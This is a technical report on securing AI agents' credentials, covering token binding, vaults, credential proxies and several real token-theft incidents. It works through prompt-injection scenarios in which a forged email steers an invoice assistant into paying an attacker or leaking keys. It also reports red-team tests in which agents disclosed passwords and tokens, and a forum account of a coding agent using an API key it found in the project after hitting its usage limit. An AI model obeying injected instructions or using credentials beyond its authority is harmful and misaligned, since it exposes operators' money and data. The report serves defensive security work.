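### The unsigned request body

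The proof covers the method and address of the request but not its body, where most payment services put the payee and amount. A proof made for paying a supplier 1,240 euros is equally valid for paying a stranger 50,000 euros, as long as the request goes to the same address and the token permits it. The proof also leaves out the part of the address after the question mark, where many services put details such as an account number.

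To exploit this, an attacker would need both the token and an unused proof, perhaps taken from a proxy that decrypts the traffic. If the bank stores the identifiers of recent proofs, it will reject a repeat. This check doesn't help if the attacker intercepts the original request and sends an altered version first, and some services can't keep such a list because their servers don't share data. Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect the body in transit.

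The omission matters more with MCP, because an MCP server usually receives every tool call at a single address. With standard DPoP, the proof for a call that reads an invoice would look much like the proof for a call that pays one. The RFC allows extra fields, so the client and server could agree to add a hash of the body.

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) is a separate standard that lets a sender sign chosen parts of a request, including a hash of the body. In their draft on agent authentication, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a version for workloads that requires a signature over the method, the path, the body's hash and the token that identifies the program. If someone changes the payee in a payment request on its way to the bank, the hash no longer matches. The signature also survives proxies and load balancers, unlike mutual TLS. But the sender has to choose the signed parts with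 care, because a signature over the path doesn't cover the server's name unless the sender adds it.

| | When the client proves possession | Does the proof protect the body? | Does it survive a proxy that decrypts traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Once per connection | Yes, through the encrypted connection | No |
| DPoP | With every request | No | Yes |
| HTTP Message Signatures, workload version | With every request | Yes | Yes, if the proxy leaves the signed parts unchanged |

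For the invoice, signing the body would prevent changes after the runtime has built the request. But if the assistant took the account number from a forged email, the runtime would sign the forged number and the signature would be valid.

### Three thefts of OAuth tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams that belongs to Salesloft and connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), an attacker used OAuth tokens associated with Drift to export large volumes of data from those accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker had also taken refresh tokens. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* (2025) adds that stolen tokens opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes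 on 9 August, before the companies involved revoked them.

Bound tokens would have stopped a thief who found only the tokens, in a log or a database copy, but it is less clear that they would have stopped the Drift attacker. Drift used its tokens while its customers were away, so its servers would have needed the private keys too. The number of organisations affected suggests that the attacker took the tokens from a shared store rather than from each customer in turn. If that store had also held the keys, the attacker would have had both.

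DPoP does not bind refresh tokens to the DPoP key for clients that have their own credentials at the authorization server, as a company like Salesloft usually does. Fett and colleagues consider this binding unnecessary because such a client has to authenticate whenever it uses a refresh token. But if the client authenticates with a shared secret, a thief who finds the secret beside the refresh tokens could request a new access token bound to the thief's own key. A company that wants protection against this kind of break-in should also authenticate with a private key that an intruder can't copy.

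The second theft reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through a supplier it had no contract with. Vercel (2026) traced the incident to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to gain further access. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai said the attacker appeared to have used one of its OAuth tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace. Context.ai had blocked an intruder in its cloud environment in March, and later learned that the intruder had probably taken some of its consumer users' tokens. Trend Micro (2026) dates the start to about February, when credential-stealing malware infected Context.ai.

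This intruder was inside the supplier's systems, so a private key stored in a file there would probably have been stolen along with the tokens. The intruder could not have taken a key held in hardware, or in a separate service that only returns signatures. They could have used such a key while inside, but once Context.ai had cut off their access, only proofs signed earlier could still have worked. Whether that would have protected Vercel depends on when the intruder used the token.

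There is much less evidence about Composio, a company that connects AI agents to other services. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, a commentary by a company that sells Google Workspace security, describes the Composio and Vercel breaches as the same attack carried out twice, using a stolen OAuth token to get in. It doesn't explain where Composio kept the token, so it's unclear whether a thief would have found a key stored with it.

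These companies held tokens on behalf of other people and used them automatically, as most agents do. Binding is more reliable when a token leaks without its private key, as could happen if an assistant pasted the token into an email or sent it to a dishonest service.

### Where the key is kept

To use a bound token elsewhere, an attacker must copy its key as well. Whether an attacker can do this through injected instructions depends on where the operator has put the key.

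| Location of the key | Can injected instructions copy it? | Can they get a request signed? |
|---|---|---|
| A file the agent can read | Yes | Yes |
| The runtime's memory | Only if the agent can run code with the runtime's privileges, or the runtime leaks the key | Yes |
| A separate signing process | No, unless the process has a flaw or weak isolation | Yes |
| Hardware | No, short of a flaw in the hardware | Yes |

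Binding adds almost nothing if the key is in a readable file, because the attacker can use the email to tell the assistant to paste both the token and the key into the confirmation message. Chromium's version of Token Binding had the same weakness, according to text/plain, because it stored the keys next to the cookies.

A key in the runtime's memory is harder to reach. A model that can only call functions for reading mail and making payments has no function that reads memory. But many agents can also run programs, and a program with the same privileges as the runtime may be able to read the runtime's memory. Error reports and memory dumps can also expose the key.

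A separate signing process holds the key under another system account and signs data the runtime sends it, so the agent can't read the key even if it can run programs. But if the process signs anything it receives, injected instructions could make the agent produce a large batch of proofs dated across the token's five-minute life and send them to the attacker with the token. The attacker could use them from another computer and, because the body is unsigned, decide later whom to pay. A stricter process would write the proof itself, take the time from its own clock and accept only the bank's address. To restrict the payee as well, it would need the whole request.

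Hardware such as a TPM gives the best protection against copying the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it where it is available but do not require it. The hardware does not control which signing requests the runtime sends to it.

The last column of the table is the same for every location because the runtime signs every request it sends. An attacker who gets the assistant to pay a forged account doesn't need to know that a key exists, because the model makes an ordinary tool call and the runtime adds the token and a valid proof.

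In the DPoP RFC, Fett and colleagues warn about a close equivalent, in which an attacker runs code inside the client and "the security of DPoP is no longer guaranteed". Even if the key can't be exported, the attacker can create new proofs for as long as the client is online, and use them on the victim's device or elsewhere. Fett and colleagues were considering hostile scripts in a web page. They found no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out, and placed the threat outside DPoP's scope. A hostile email can have a similar effect on an agent without running any code of its own.

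The same passage describes how hostile code can get around the key by quietly starting a new OAuth approval and binding the resulting tokens to the attacker's key. This is even easier when an agent approves access for a "new billing portal", because the portal is the client and generates the key itself, so the token is properly bound but to the wrong party's key.

Even so, a key that can't be copied reduces what an attacker gains. An attacker can use a stolen bearer token without the assistant, but if the key is held in hardware and the bank requires nonces, the attacker has to keep steering the assistant and loses access when the operator stops it. The attacker's requests also come from the operator's systems, where logs may record them.

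### Workload identity and attestation

A runtime also needs a way to get its first credential. If a developer puts a password in a configuration file, anyone who reads the file can obtain tokens bound to their own key. Workload identity systems avoid the stored password by examining the running program before giving it a credential.

The best-known design is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It gives each program an address-like name, such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-assistant`. Kasselman and colleagues describe how a program proves that it is entitled to its name. A provisioning component collects evidence about the program and its surroundings, such as which server it runs on, which platform started it and whether its files match an approved version. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential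 and a fresh key. It can repeat these checks before it issues the next credential.

In attestation, hardware or another trusted component confirms such evidence. This can stop an attacker's program on another server from posing as the invoice assistant and can detect a modified runtime. However, one of SPIFFE's three credential formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer credential. It isn't bound to a key, so a thief can copy it and use it until it expires.

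Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether an attacker is influencing it. Suppose the company runs two copies of the assistant and only one has read the attacker's email. Both run the approved software on an approved server with the same model, so both pass attestation and receive valid credentials. Even a hash of the model and its standing instructions would still match, because the email is ordinary input. Shorter-lived credentials don't help either, since the next attestation gives the same result.

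Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't make it use or disclose them. The model can't handle a key directly under this rule, but the runtime still uses the key for whatever the model requests. Authenticated requests can therefore still do harm, like any other misuse of the agent's legitimate access.

### Who supports binding

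Most of the pieces are finished standards, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects many agents to their tools, still uses bearer tokens. Its July 2026 text requires clients to send the access token after the word "Bearer" in every request, and cites the bearer token standard but not DPoP. A client that follows the text can't simply switch to bound tokens, because a server that supports DPoP must reject a bound token sent this way.

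Binding only the refresh token to a key is a partial solution that needs no change to MCP servers. RFC 9449 lets an authorization server do this when the client has no credentials of its own, as is common for applications on a user's computer. The access token remains a bearer token, so the client sends proofs to the authorization server and ordinary bearer tokens to the MCP server. A thief could use a copied access token until it expired but could not renew it without the key. If access tokens lasted five minutes, this would remove most of the benefit of copying a token from a laptop.

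Support is stronger in two other settings. Mutual TLS is common inside company networks, where software such as Istio and Linkerd sets up authenticated connections between programs. For high-security uses of OAuth, Kasselman and colleagues point to the FAPI 2.0 Security Profile, which originated in banking and requires access tokens bound through mutual TLS or DPoP. A bank that follows it would suit the invoice assistant, as long as the assistant's runtime calls the bank directly or its MCP server can handle the keys.

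Browsers are also returning to the idea. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced in February that Chrome would introduce Device Bound Session Credentials, which let a website tie a login session to one device. The browser keeps a private key in secure storage, possibly a TPM, and the site can ask for proof that the browser still has it. If an agent works in the user's browser, this would make a copied session cookie much less useful. But an agent that clicks the approve button on the user's own device would still pass the check, just as the user would.

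Many services can't bind tokens to a key yet. A static API key has no public key attached, so the service has nothing to check a signature against. Most of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues measured didn't use OAuth, and would have to adopt it before they could use DPoP. Even then, DPoP wouldn't protect a static key that the MCP server uses at the bank.

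## Vaults that store and issue secrets

A service that accepts static keys can't tell who is presenting one, so a company that depends on such keys has to control who can read them and how long they work. Many companies do this with a vault, a service that stores secrets for other programs and releases them on request. HashiCorp Vault and Microsoft's Azure Key Vault are two common ones.

Without a vault, the bank's API key might sit in a configuration file on the assistant's server, on a developer's laptop and in an old version of the code. A vault encrypts the key and keeps it in one place, so a thief who copies the vault's disk gets unreadable data. An access policy lists the secrets each program may read. For example, the company might let the invoice assistant's runtime read the bank key but not the payroll password.

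The vault also records requests in an audit log. Microsoft explains that an entry in Azure Key Vault's log includes the time of the request and the caller's identity and IP address. An investigator could see from the log that the runtime read the bank key at ten o'clock, but would need the bank's records to see which payments it then made with the key.

Many vaults can also rotate secrets, which means replacing them regularly. For a database password, the vault generates a new one, sets it in the database and gives it to programs the next time they ask. A stolen copy of the old password then stops working. But rotation doesn't undo what a thief has already done. For example, a thief who has created an account no longer needs the stolen password. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding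 leaked secrets, advises companies to check their logs for new keys, accounts and permissions after replacing a leaked secret.

### A database login that lasts 15 minutes

Some vaults can create a secret when a program asks for it, instead of storing one in advance. These dynamic secrets come with a lease, a set period after which the vault deletes or disables them.

Suppose the company keeps its supplier records in a database, and the assistant needs to compare the account number on the invoice with the one on file. An administrator has given the vault a database account that can create and delete logins, along with a template for this kind of lookup. The runtime gets its login as follows:

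```
10:00:00  The runtime proves its identity and asks for a "supplier lookup" login
10:00:01  The vault creates the login lookup-7f3k with a random password
          Permission: read the suppliers table
          Lease: 15 minutes
10:00:05  The runtime reads the supplier's account number
10:15:01  The vault deletes lookup-7f3k from the database
```

The company could instead give the assistant a permanent password that several programs share.

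| Event | Permanent shared password | 15-minute login |
|---|---|---|
| A thief finds it in a log the next day | It works | It fails |
| A thief copies it one minute after the vault issues it | It works until someone changes it | It works for another 14 minutes |
| The company discovers the leak | Staff change the password, and every program that uses it needs the new one | Staff delete one login, and other programs keep running |
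| An odd query appears in the database's log | Any program with the password could have sent it | The login's name leads to one task |
| A malicious email leads the assistant to run a harmful query | It runs if the password permits it | It runs if the login permits it |

Like a short-lived token, the short-lived login works best against someone who steals it close to or after its expiry. A single query can copy the whole suppliers table, so during those 15 minutes the restriction to one table limits the damage more than the lease does. The lease is also longer than necessary, because the assistant was finished with the login after four seconds and the runtime could have asked the vault to delete it then. Some databases keep existing connections open after the vault deletes a login, so the vault should close those too.

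A vault can issue dynamic secrets only if it can create and delete credentials at the service, which most databases and large cloud platforms allow. If a bank issues its API keys by hand through a website, the vault can only store the key that someone pastes in, and storing it doesn't make it expire sooner. NIST advises companies to issue agents' credentials dynamically, restrict them to the intended recipient and keep them valid only as long as necessary, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

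The vault also needs its own database account, which is usually long-lived and has more privileges than any login the vault creates. A break-in at the vault could therefore do far more harm than the theft of one password.

### The first credential

The vault can't give the database login to every program that requests it, so the runtime has to prove its identity. If it uses a password, the company has to store that password outside the vault, perhaps in the same configuration file that used to contain the bank key. This is the first-credential problem, or "secret zero". Anyone who obtains the password can read every secret that the vault's policy allows the runtime to read.

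Attackers look for the tokens that programs present to a vault when they ask for secrets. Microsoft (2026) reports that one person published 14 malicious software packages within four hours on 28 May 2026, with names resembling those of well-known packages. The packages collected cloud credentials and HashiCorp Vault tokens from the computers of developers who installed them.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reported that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, called client secrets. An application in Microsoft's cloud can use a client secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as a service principal (an account for a program). Five minutes after it started searching, one agent had found a client secret in public code, signed in as the application and begun taking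 data from Azure Key Vault.

Help Net Security reports that a batch of the agent's requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version and the same credentials.

It signed in with a valid secret, so Key Vault treated it as the application and it didn't have to break the vault's encryption. The audit log would also have recorded the application's identity, though perhaps with an unfamiliar IP address.

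Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes was the time in one observed case and not an average. That time was counted from the start of the search, so the secret could have been public for much longer. Help Net Security identifies the attacker's software as ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security with AI agents, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic software in general. A credential that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless to the agent unless the agent had searched within minutes of the leak.

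Attackers can also destroy a vault. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes another Azure intrusion, in which the attacker used two compromised service principals. With one of them, the attacker attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. The attacker deleted a Key Vault and most of the storage accounts they targeted, though deletion locks blocked some operations. The client secret for one service principal had appeared in a public GitHub discussion, but Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker got in that way. A company that keeps its only copy of a secret in a vault needs backups and protection against deletion.

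Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them, according to Infobae. With this form of workload identity, the cloud platform confirms a program's identity, so developers have no client secret to leave in their code. This prevents the kind of leak that started the Key Vault intrusion, but an attacker could still control what the program does.

### How many secrets leak

Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.2 million of them were for AI services, an increase of 81%. GitGuardian sells products that address the problem it measures.

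Many of these secrets may not work, so the total is a poor measure of how many grant access. In a separate count, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified 2,117 of them, about 9%, as valid. A more useful figure comes from January 2026, when GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked. Their owners had neither replaced them nor set them to expire.

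A secret deleted from code can still be found, because Git, the software that tracks changes to code, keeps earlier versions. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave it to an ARTEX agent that had no special tool for finding secrets. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine, including a cloud key that the developer had removed in the next change. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only discovery. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise companies to revoke or replace any secret exposed in public code without waiting for signs of abuse, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

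AI coding tools may be adding to the leaks. GitGuardian found that, on public GitHub, commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. It attributes this to the speed of development rather than to carelessness by one assistant. People who use Claude Code may also work on projects that need more keys, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tool contributes.

### Where a secret goes after delivery

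After a vault delivers a secret, it can still cancel the secret later, but it can't control who copies it in the meantime. An ordinary program might keep a database password in memory, use it to connect and then discard it. An agent is more likely to leave copies behind, because its software records much of what the model reads and writes.

Suppose the developer gives the model a tool that returns the database password from the vault. The password could then end up in all of these places:

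| Place | How the password gets there |
|---|---|
| Model context | The runtime adds the tool's result to the text that the model reads at each step, and may send that text to an outside model provider |
| Conversation history | The software saves the exchange so that the user can return to it |
| Logs | The runtime records tool calls and results to help developers find faults |
| Memory | The model writes the password in a note for later tasks |
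| Generated code | The model types the password into a script that it writes |
| Error messages | A failed connection prints its settings, and the runtime returns them to the model |

The last route can expose the password even if the model never requests it, since the runtime may fetch it and the database software may then print it. The vault's log would show a single read in every case.

A 15-minute lease makes most of these copies harmless by the next day. A copy of the bank's permanent API key stays useful until someone replaces the key, and the company may not know the copy exists.

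Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Claude Code can copy secrets into a settings file. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the tool saves the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro, a security vendor, found 104,185 public copies of these files on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. It also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and deployment notes.

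Claude Code configures Git on the developer's computer to ignore the settings file. That rule isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect a copy on another machine. Scanners also often miss these secrets, because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word.

Generated code can expose a secret to anyone who visits a website. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's developer forum, a physician building a medical app reports that a coding agent put an API key in the part of the app that runs in visitors' browsers, and that someone copied the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but visitors can read a key placed there because a browser has to download the code it runs.

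Giving the secret to the runtime instead of the model avoids some of these copies, as long as the agent can't read the runtime's files and settings. Microsoft (2026) found a flaw of this kind in a tool that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub projects. The tool could remove secrets from the environment of commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading function had no such restriction. It could open a system file that listed the runtime's environment variables, including the API key for Anthropic's models. The agent also read comments from strangers, any of which could have contained instructions to open that file. Anthropic fixed the flaw after Microsoft reported it. Some designs instead keep the secret in a separate program that the agent can't inspect.

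### Agents that revealed their keys

In March 2026, an attacker obtained an API key by asking an agent for it (METR, 2026). A researcher at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was running agents on a personal cloud server through a web dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. The dashboard's code, which came largely from an AI tool, had a flaw that silently disabled the login and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching newly registered web addresses for words related to AI agents.

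The attacker told an agent to reveal the key for its model provider, then added their own key to the server so they could get back in. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR did not lose that money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

METR didn't notice the theft earlier because its normal work also uses models heavily and produces many spurious errors about usage limits. It wasn't paying for the credits, so the theft didn't show up on a bill, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials.

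Encrypted storage would not have prevented this theft if the agent could still read the key. A key that expired after an hour might have cut the attacker's use from three weeks to an hour, but only if the attacker couldn't return to the server for the next key. A spending limit would have capped the loss wherever the key was.

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested how agents handle credentials when someone tries to trick them. Both work for Okta, which sells identity management. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through chat applications, with several language models.

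In one test, the agent had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions. When the form asked for an email address, the agent entered all its stored credentials, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token, though nobody had told it to reveal them.

The Mac's Keychain is a small vault that encrypts passwords and asks the user before releasing them. In one test with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user had chosen "always allow" for certain items. The Keychain followed that policy, so the agent could retrieve a Wi-Fi password and send it to an attacker through the Telegram chat service.

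In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the user's Telegram account. They asked the agent to display an OAuth token in a window on the computer, saying the chat would be insecure. The agent agreed. They then reset the agent, which erased its record of the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one that showed the token. In another test, an agent disclosed a refresh token for a Gmail account and only then warned that the user should revoke it.

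Agents running on Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. Kirk told IT Brew in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that attackers need to work "long and slow". Kirk and Daly describe individual cases and give no success rates, so their tests show that recent models can disclose secrets but not how often they would.

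### Which abuses a vault reduces

A vault helps most against credential theft, particularly when the thief finds an old copy of a secret or searches places where it should never have been. It can also keep secrets from agents that would otherwise find them by accident. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that a coding agent reached its usage limit and wrote a script that called a paid service instead, using an API key it found in a file in the project folder. The script made 1,917 requests in a day and cost about $453. The report is unverified, but a vault would have suited this situation well because the key belonged to the application, and the vault's policy could have refused it to the coding agent.

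A vault reduces excess authority only if someone writes narrow policies and templates. If the vault creates each database login with full administrative powers, the assistant has those powers for 15 minutes and can get them again whenever it asks.

A broad policy can also let an attacker gain new authority through the vault. If the runtime may read every secret in the finance department, a malicious email could lead the assistant to request the payroll password, even though its task was only to pay an invoice. A policy that let it read only the bank key would block the request. The vault isn't involved when an agent approves access on a consent screen, so it wouldn't stop the attacker's "billing portal" from getting its own token for the mailbox.

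Rotating secrets does little while an attacker is steering the assistant, because the runtime fetches the new secret the next time it needs one. If the assistant pays 1,240 euros to a forged account, the policy allows the runtime to read the bank key, and the vault logs the read as a routine request.

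## Proxies that use a secret without showing it to the agent

When a vault gives the bank's API key to the agent's runtime, the key can leak through the runtime's memory, files or settings. A credential proxy keeps the key out of the runtime. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy, which runs outside the agent's reach, adds the key before forwarding the request to the bank.

The design depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine where the agent's programs run. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and handles the requests that leave it. The agent can name a connection, such as "company bank account", and the proxy looks up the address and the key. Or the agent can send a meaningless placeholder where the key belongs, and the proxy replaces it with the key. Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the documentation for one such product, describes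 a proxy that accepts requests with either no credential or a dummy one. Placeholders suit existing programs that won't start without a key, because those programs need no changes.

### One payment through a proxy

Suppose the bank accepts only a static API key. An administrator gives the key to the proxy, along with the one host (the name of a server on the network) that may receive it:

```
secret name:    BANK_API_KEY
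real value:     (held outside the sandbox)
placeholder:    placeholder-7c21
allowed host:   bank.example
location:       request header
```

Inside the sandbox, the environment variable `BANK_API_KEY` contains only the placeholder. The assistant's payment program reads it and builds an ordinary request:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7c21

{ "amount": "1240.00", "currency": "EUR",
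  "payee_account": "NL00BANK0123456789" }
```

The bank receives the same request with the real key after the word "Bearer".

Encryption complicates this swap. The payment program expects an encrypted connection to the bank, and a proxy that merely forwarded the encrypted data could neither read the header nor change it. The usual solution uses a certificate authority, whose signature on a server's certificate leads other software to trust that server. The operator creates a private authority for the proxy and installs it in the sandbox as trusted. 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, documentation from a small company that hosts agents, describes this arrangement. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

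1. The payment program opens an encrypted connection to `bank.example`, and the proxy answers in the bank's place.
2. The proxy presents a certificate for `bank.example` signed by its own authority, which the sandbox accepts.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the key may go to this host and replaces the placeholder.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real bank, and sends the altered request.
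5. The bank's reply reaches the proxy over the second connection, and the proxy returns it to the payment program over the first.

The header with the real key exists only in the proxy and on the second connection, so the payment program never receives it. If the attacker's email led the assistant to print its environment variables or record its own network traffic, it would find `placeholder-7c21`.

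A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can restrict where an agent connects, but it can't insert a key into an encrypted request. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox, for example, by default checks only the host name that a program supplies when it connects. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get past this check with domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request.

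A platform doesn't need to intercept MCP connections if it makes them itself. When the model calls a tool, the platform's software contacts the MCP server from outside the sandbox and adds the token there.

### One secret for one destination

The list of allowed hosts is as important as the placeholder. Without it, an attacker could have the assistant send the placeholder to the attacker's own server, and the proxy would helpfully fill in the real key. With the settings above, the proxy would treat the assistant's requests like this:

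| What the assistant does | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Pays the supplier through `bank.example` | The real key |
| Sends the same request to `attacker.example` | The placeholder, or nothing if the proxy blocks the host |
| Pastes `BANK_API_KEY` into the confirmation email | The placeholder |
| Pays 1,240 euros to a forged account through `bank.example` | The real key |

The attacker can't use the placeholder outside the sandbox. In the last row, however, the attacker doesn't need the key, because the proxy adds it to any request to the right host.

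### Sixteen probes of one product

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a proxy that has the agent name the connection it wants to use. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. The vault stores a record, called a connector, for each outside service, with the service's address, the secret and the header that carries the secret. Code in the sandbox receives only a list of connector names.

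On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments inside the product's Python sandbox, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

In the GitHub experiment, the code made a request without an authorization header, and GitHub answered it as a signed-in user's request. Something outside the code's view had therefore added the credential. The sandbox's environment variables contained no match for known types of secret. Requests to two echo services, which send back the headers they receive, returned no token. OpenAI's interface, called while the GitHub connector was attached, replied that the request had no authentication, so the proxy had not sent the GitHub token there.

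The researchers searched more widely in the FRED experiment. They again found no secret in the environment variables, and they found no files in 12 usual places for credentials. None of three echo services returned a token. The researchers also probed two internal addresses where a program on a cloud server can often collect the server's own credentials, and both attempts timed out after six seconds. All 16 probes had the expected security outcome.

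The FRED connector exposed nothing, but it failed to authenticate. FRED expects its key in the URL's query string, but the connector put it in a header, so FRED returned an error that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security probes and conclude that keeping secrets in one place doesn't ensure that each one reaches its service in the right form. The failure also makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence, because a secret's absence from an echo service is reassuring only if the proxy can deliver the secret to the right service. The researchers showed such delivery only for GitHub.

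The study is a useful check that the product works as described under ordinary conditions, but its sample is small and the product's makers chose it. They did not test redirects, DNS rebinding (changing the network address behind a host name) or a permitted destination that an attacker had taken over. Their searches relied on known token formats and could have missed an unfamiliar one. They also didn't run an agent against prompt injection, which they name as the most valuable next test.

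The researchers scored eight threats from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, using their own judgement rather than measurements, and multiplied the two scores.

| Threat | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Secret sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a secret in its environment | 20 | 4 |
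| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Secret leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The over-privileged connector keeps the highest score because a proxy doesn't narrow what a key permits. The product's sellers have little reason to understate its benefits, so their low estimate of its benefit here is fairly credible. The drop in the prompt injection score from 25 to 12 is harder to interpret, because the proxy hinders injections that try to steal the key but has no effect on those that ask for a payment.

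Published research offers little to compare these results with. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers on the software around agents by main subject. Two fell under identity and credential delegation, and one under control of outgoing network traffic. There is better evidence that leaving keys within an agent's reach is dangerous. Rashidi confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database that a malicious code repository could extract Anthropic API keys through Claude Code before the user had said they trusted the repository. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

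### What the platforms offer in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer placeholder substitution for agents in their hosted sandboxes. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes the version in Managed Agents, a service in beta. A developer creates a vault for each end user and attaches it when starting a session. For an MCP server, the platform adds the token to any connection made to that server's address. For other services, the sandbox gets a placeholder in an environment variable, and the platform replaces it with the secret as a request leaves the sandbox.

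The vault's credentials apply to every agent in a session. A sub-agent set up with the same MCP server as the main agent therefore uses the same token, with the same permissions.

OpenAI's Agents API works similarly but has two lists of hosts, one for where the sandbox can connect and one for where the proxy may supply the secret. The sandbox could then read a public website without the proxy sending the bank key there. OpenAI accepts only exact host names on the second list, and the proxy supplies the secret only over encrypted connections.

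Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, puts the proxy on the developer's own computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the real key usually stays in the operating system's password store, and the proxy overwrites the authorization header of matching requests with the key. For unusual services, an experimental option replaces a placeholder anywhere in the request with the key. On a Linux machine without a password store, the key is kept in an ordinary file protected only by file permissions.

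| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts that can receive the secret | A list, or any host if the developer chooses | A list of exact names | A fixed list for each built-in service, with wildcards possible for custom secrets |
| Where the secret can go | Header, body or both | Header | Header, or anywhere in the request for custom secrets |
| How a replaced secret reaches a running agent | Automatically, at the next periodic check | It doesn't, and the developer has to start a new session | At once if the secret belongs to one sandbox, otherwise in a new sandbox |

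If the company replaces the bank key after a leak while an assistant is working, an OpenAI session keeps the old key in its settings and can no longer pay. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, avoids this because its proxy looks up the current key for every matching request.

1Password, a password manager, takes a different approach in its connection to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to SiliconANGLE's *1Password extends OpenAI collaboration with Codex MCP server for just-in-time credential access* (2026), after the user authenticates, the system mounts the secrets in a runtime environment, uses them and discards them. The values stay out of the code and the model's context. But the program that uses a secret has to receive its real value, which it wouldn't with a placeholder. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* makes the general point that agent-generated code can read a stored secret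 once someone injects it into the agent's environment. Docker's proxy can also fetch a secret from 1Password on the host and add it to the request there, so the sandbox gets only a placeholder.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex avoids the problem for some tasks by making secrets available only during setup, when the environment downloads what it needs, and removing them before the agent starts. This works for installing private software, but an assistant that has to pay an invoice needs the bank key after setup.

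None of the platforms covers every connection. MCP servers that run inside the sandbox and communicate through standard input and output still take credentials from the environment. OpenAI notes that other code can read them there. On Anthropic's and OpenAI's platforms, companies that run their own sandboxes don't get placeholder substitution and have to set up a proxy themselves.

Placeholders also fail when a program has to compute something from the secret. For example, Amazon's cloud services expect a signature computed from the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation. This is similar to using a separate signing process.

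### How the secret can still get out

Pluto Security, which reviewed Managed Agents, writes that the vault "structurally prevents credential theft via prompt injection". This is true of direct theft, in which the agent reads the key and sends it away. Several indirect routes may still work, depending on what the permitted service does with a request and how the operator has set up the proxy.

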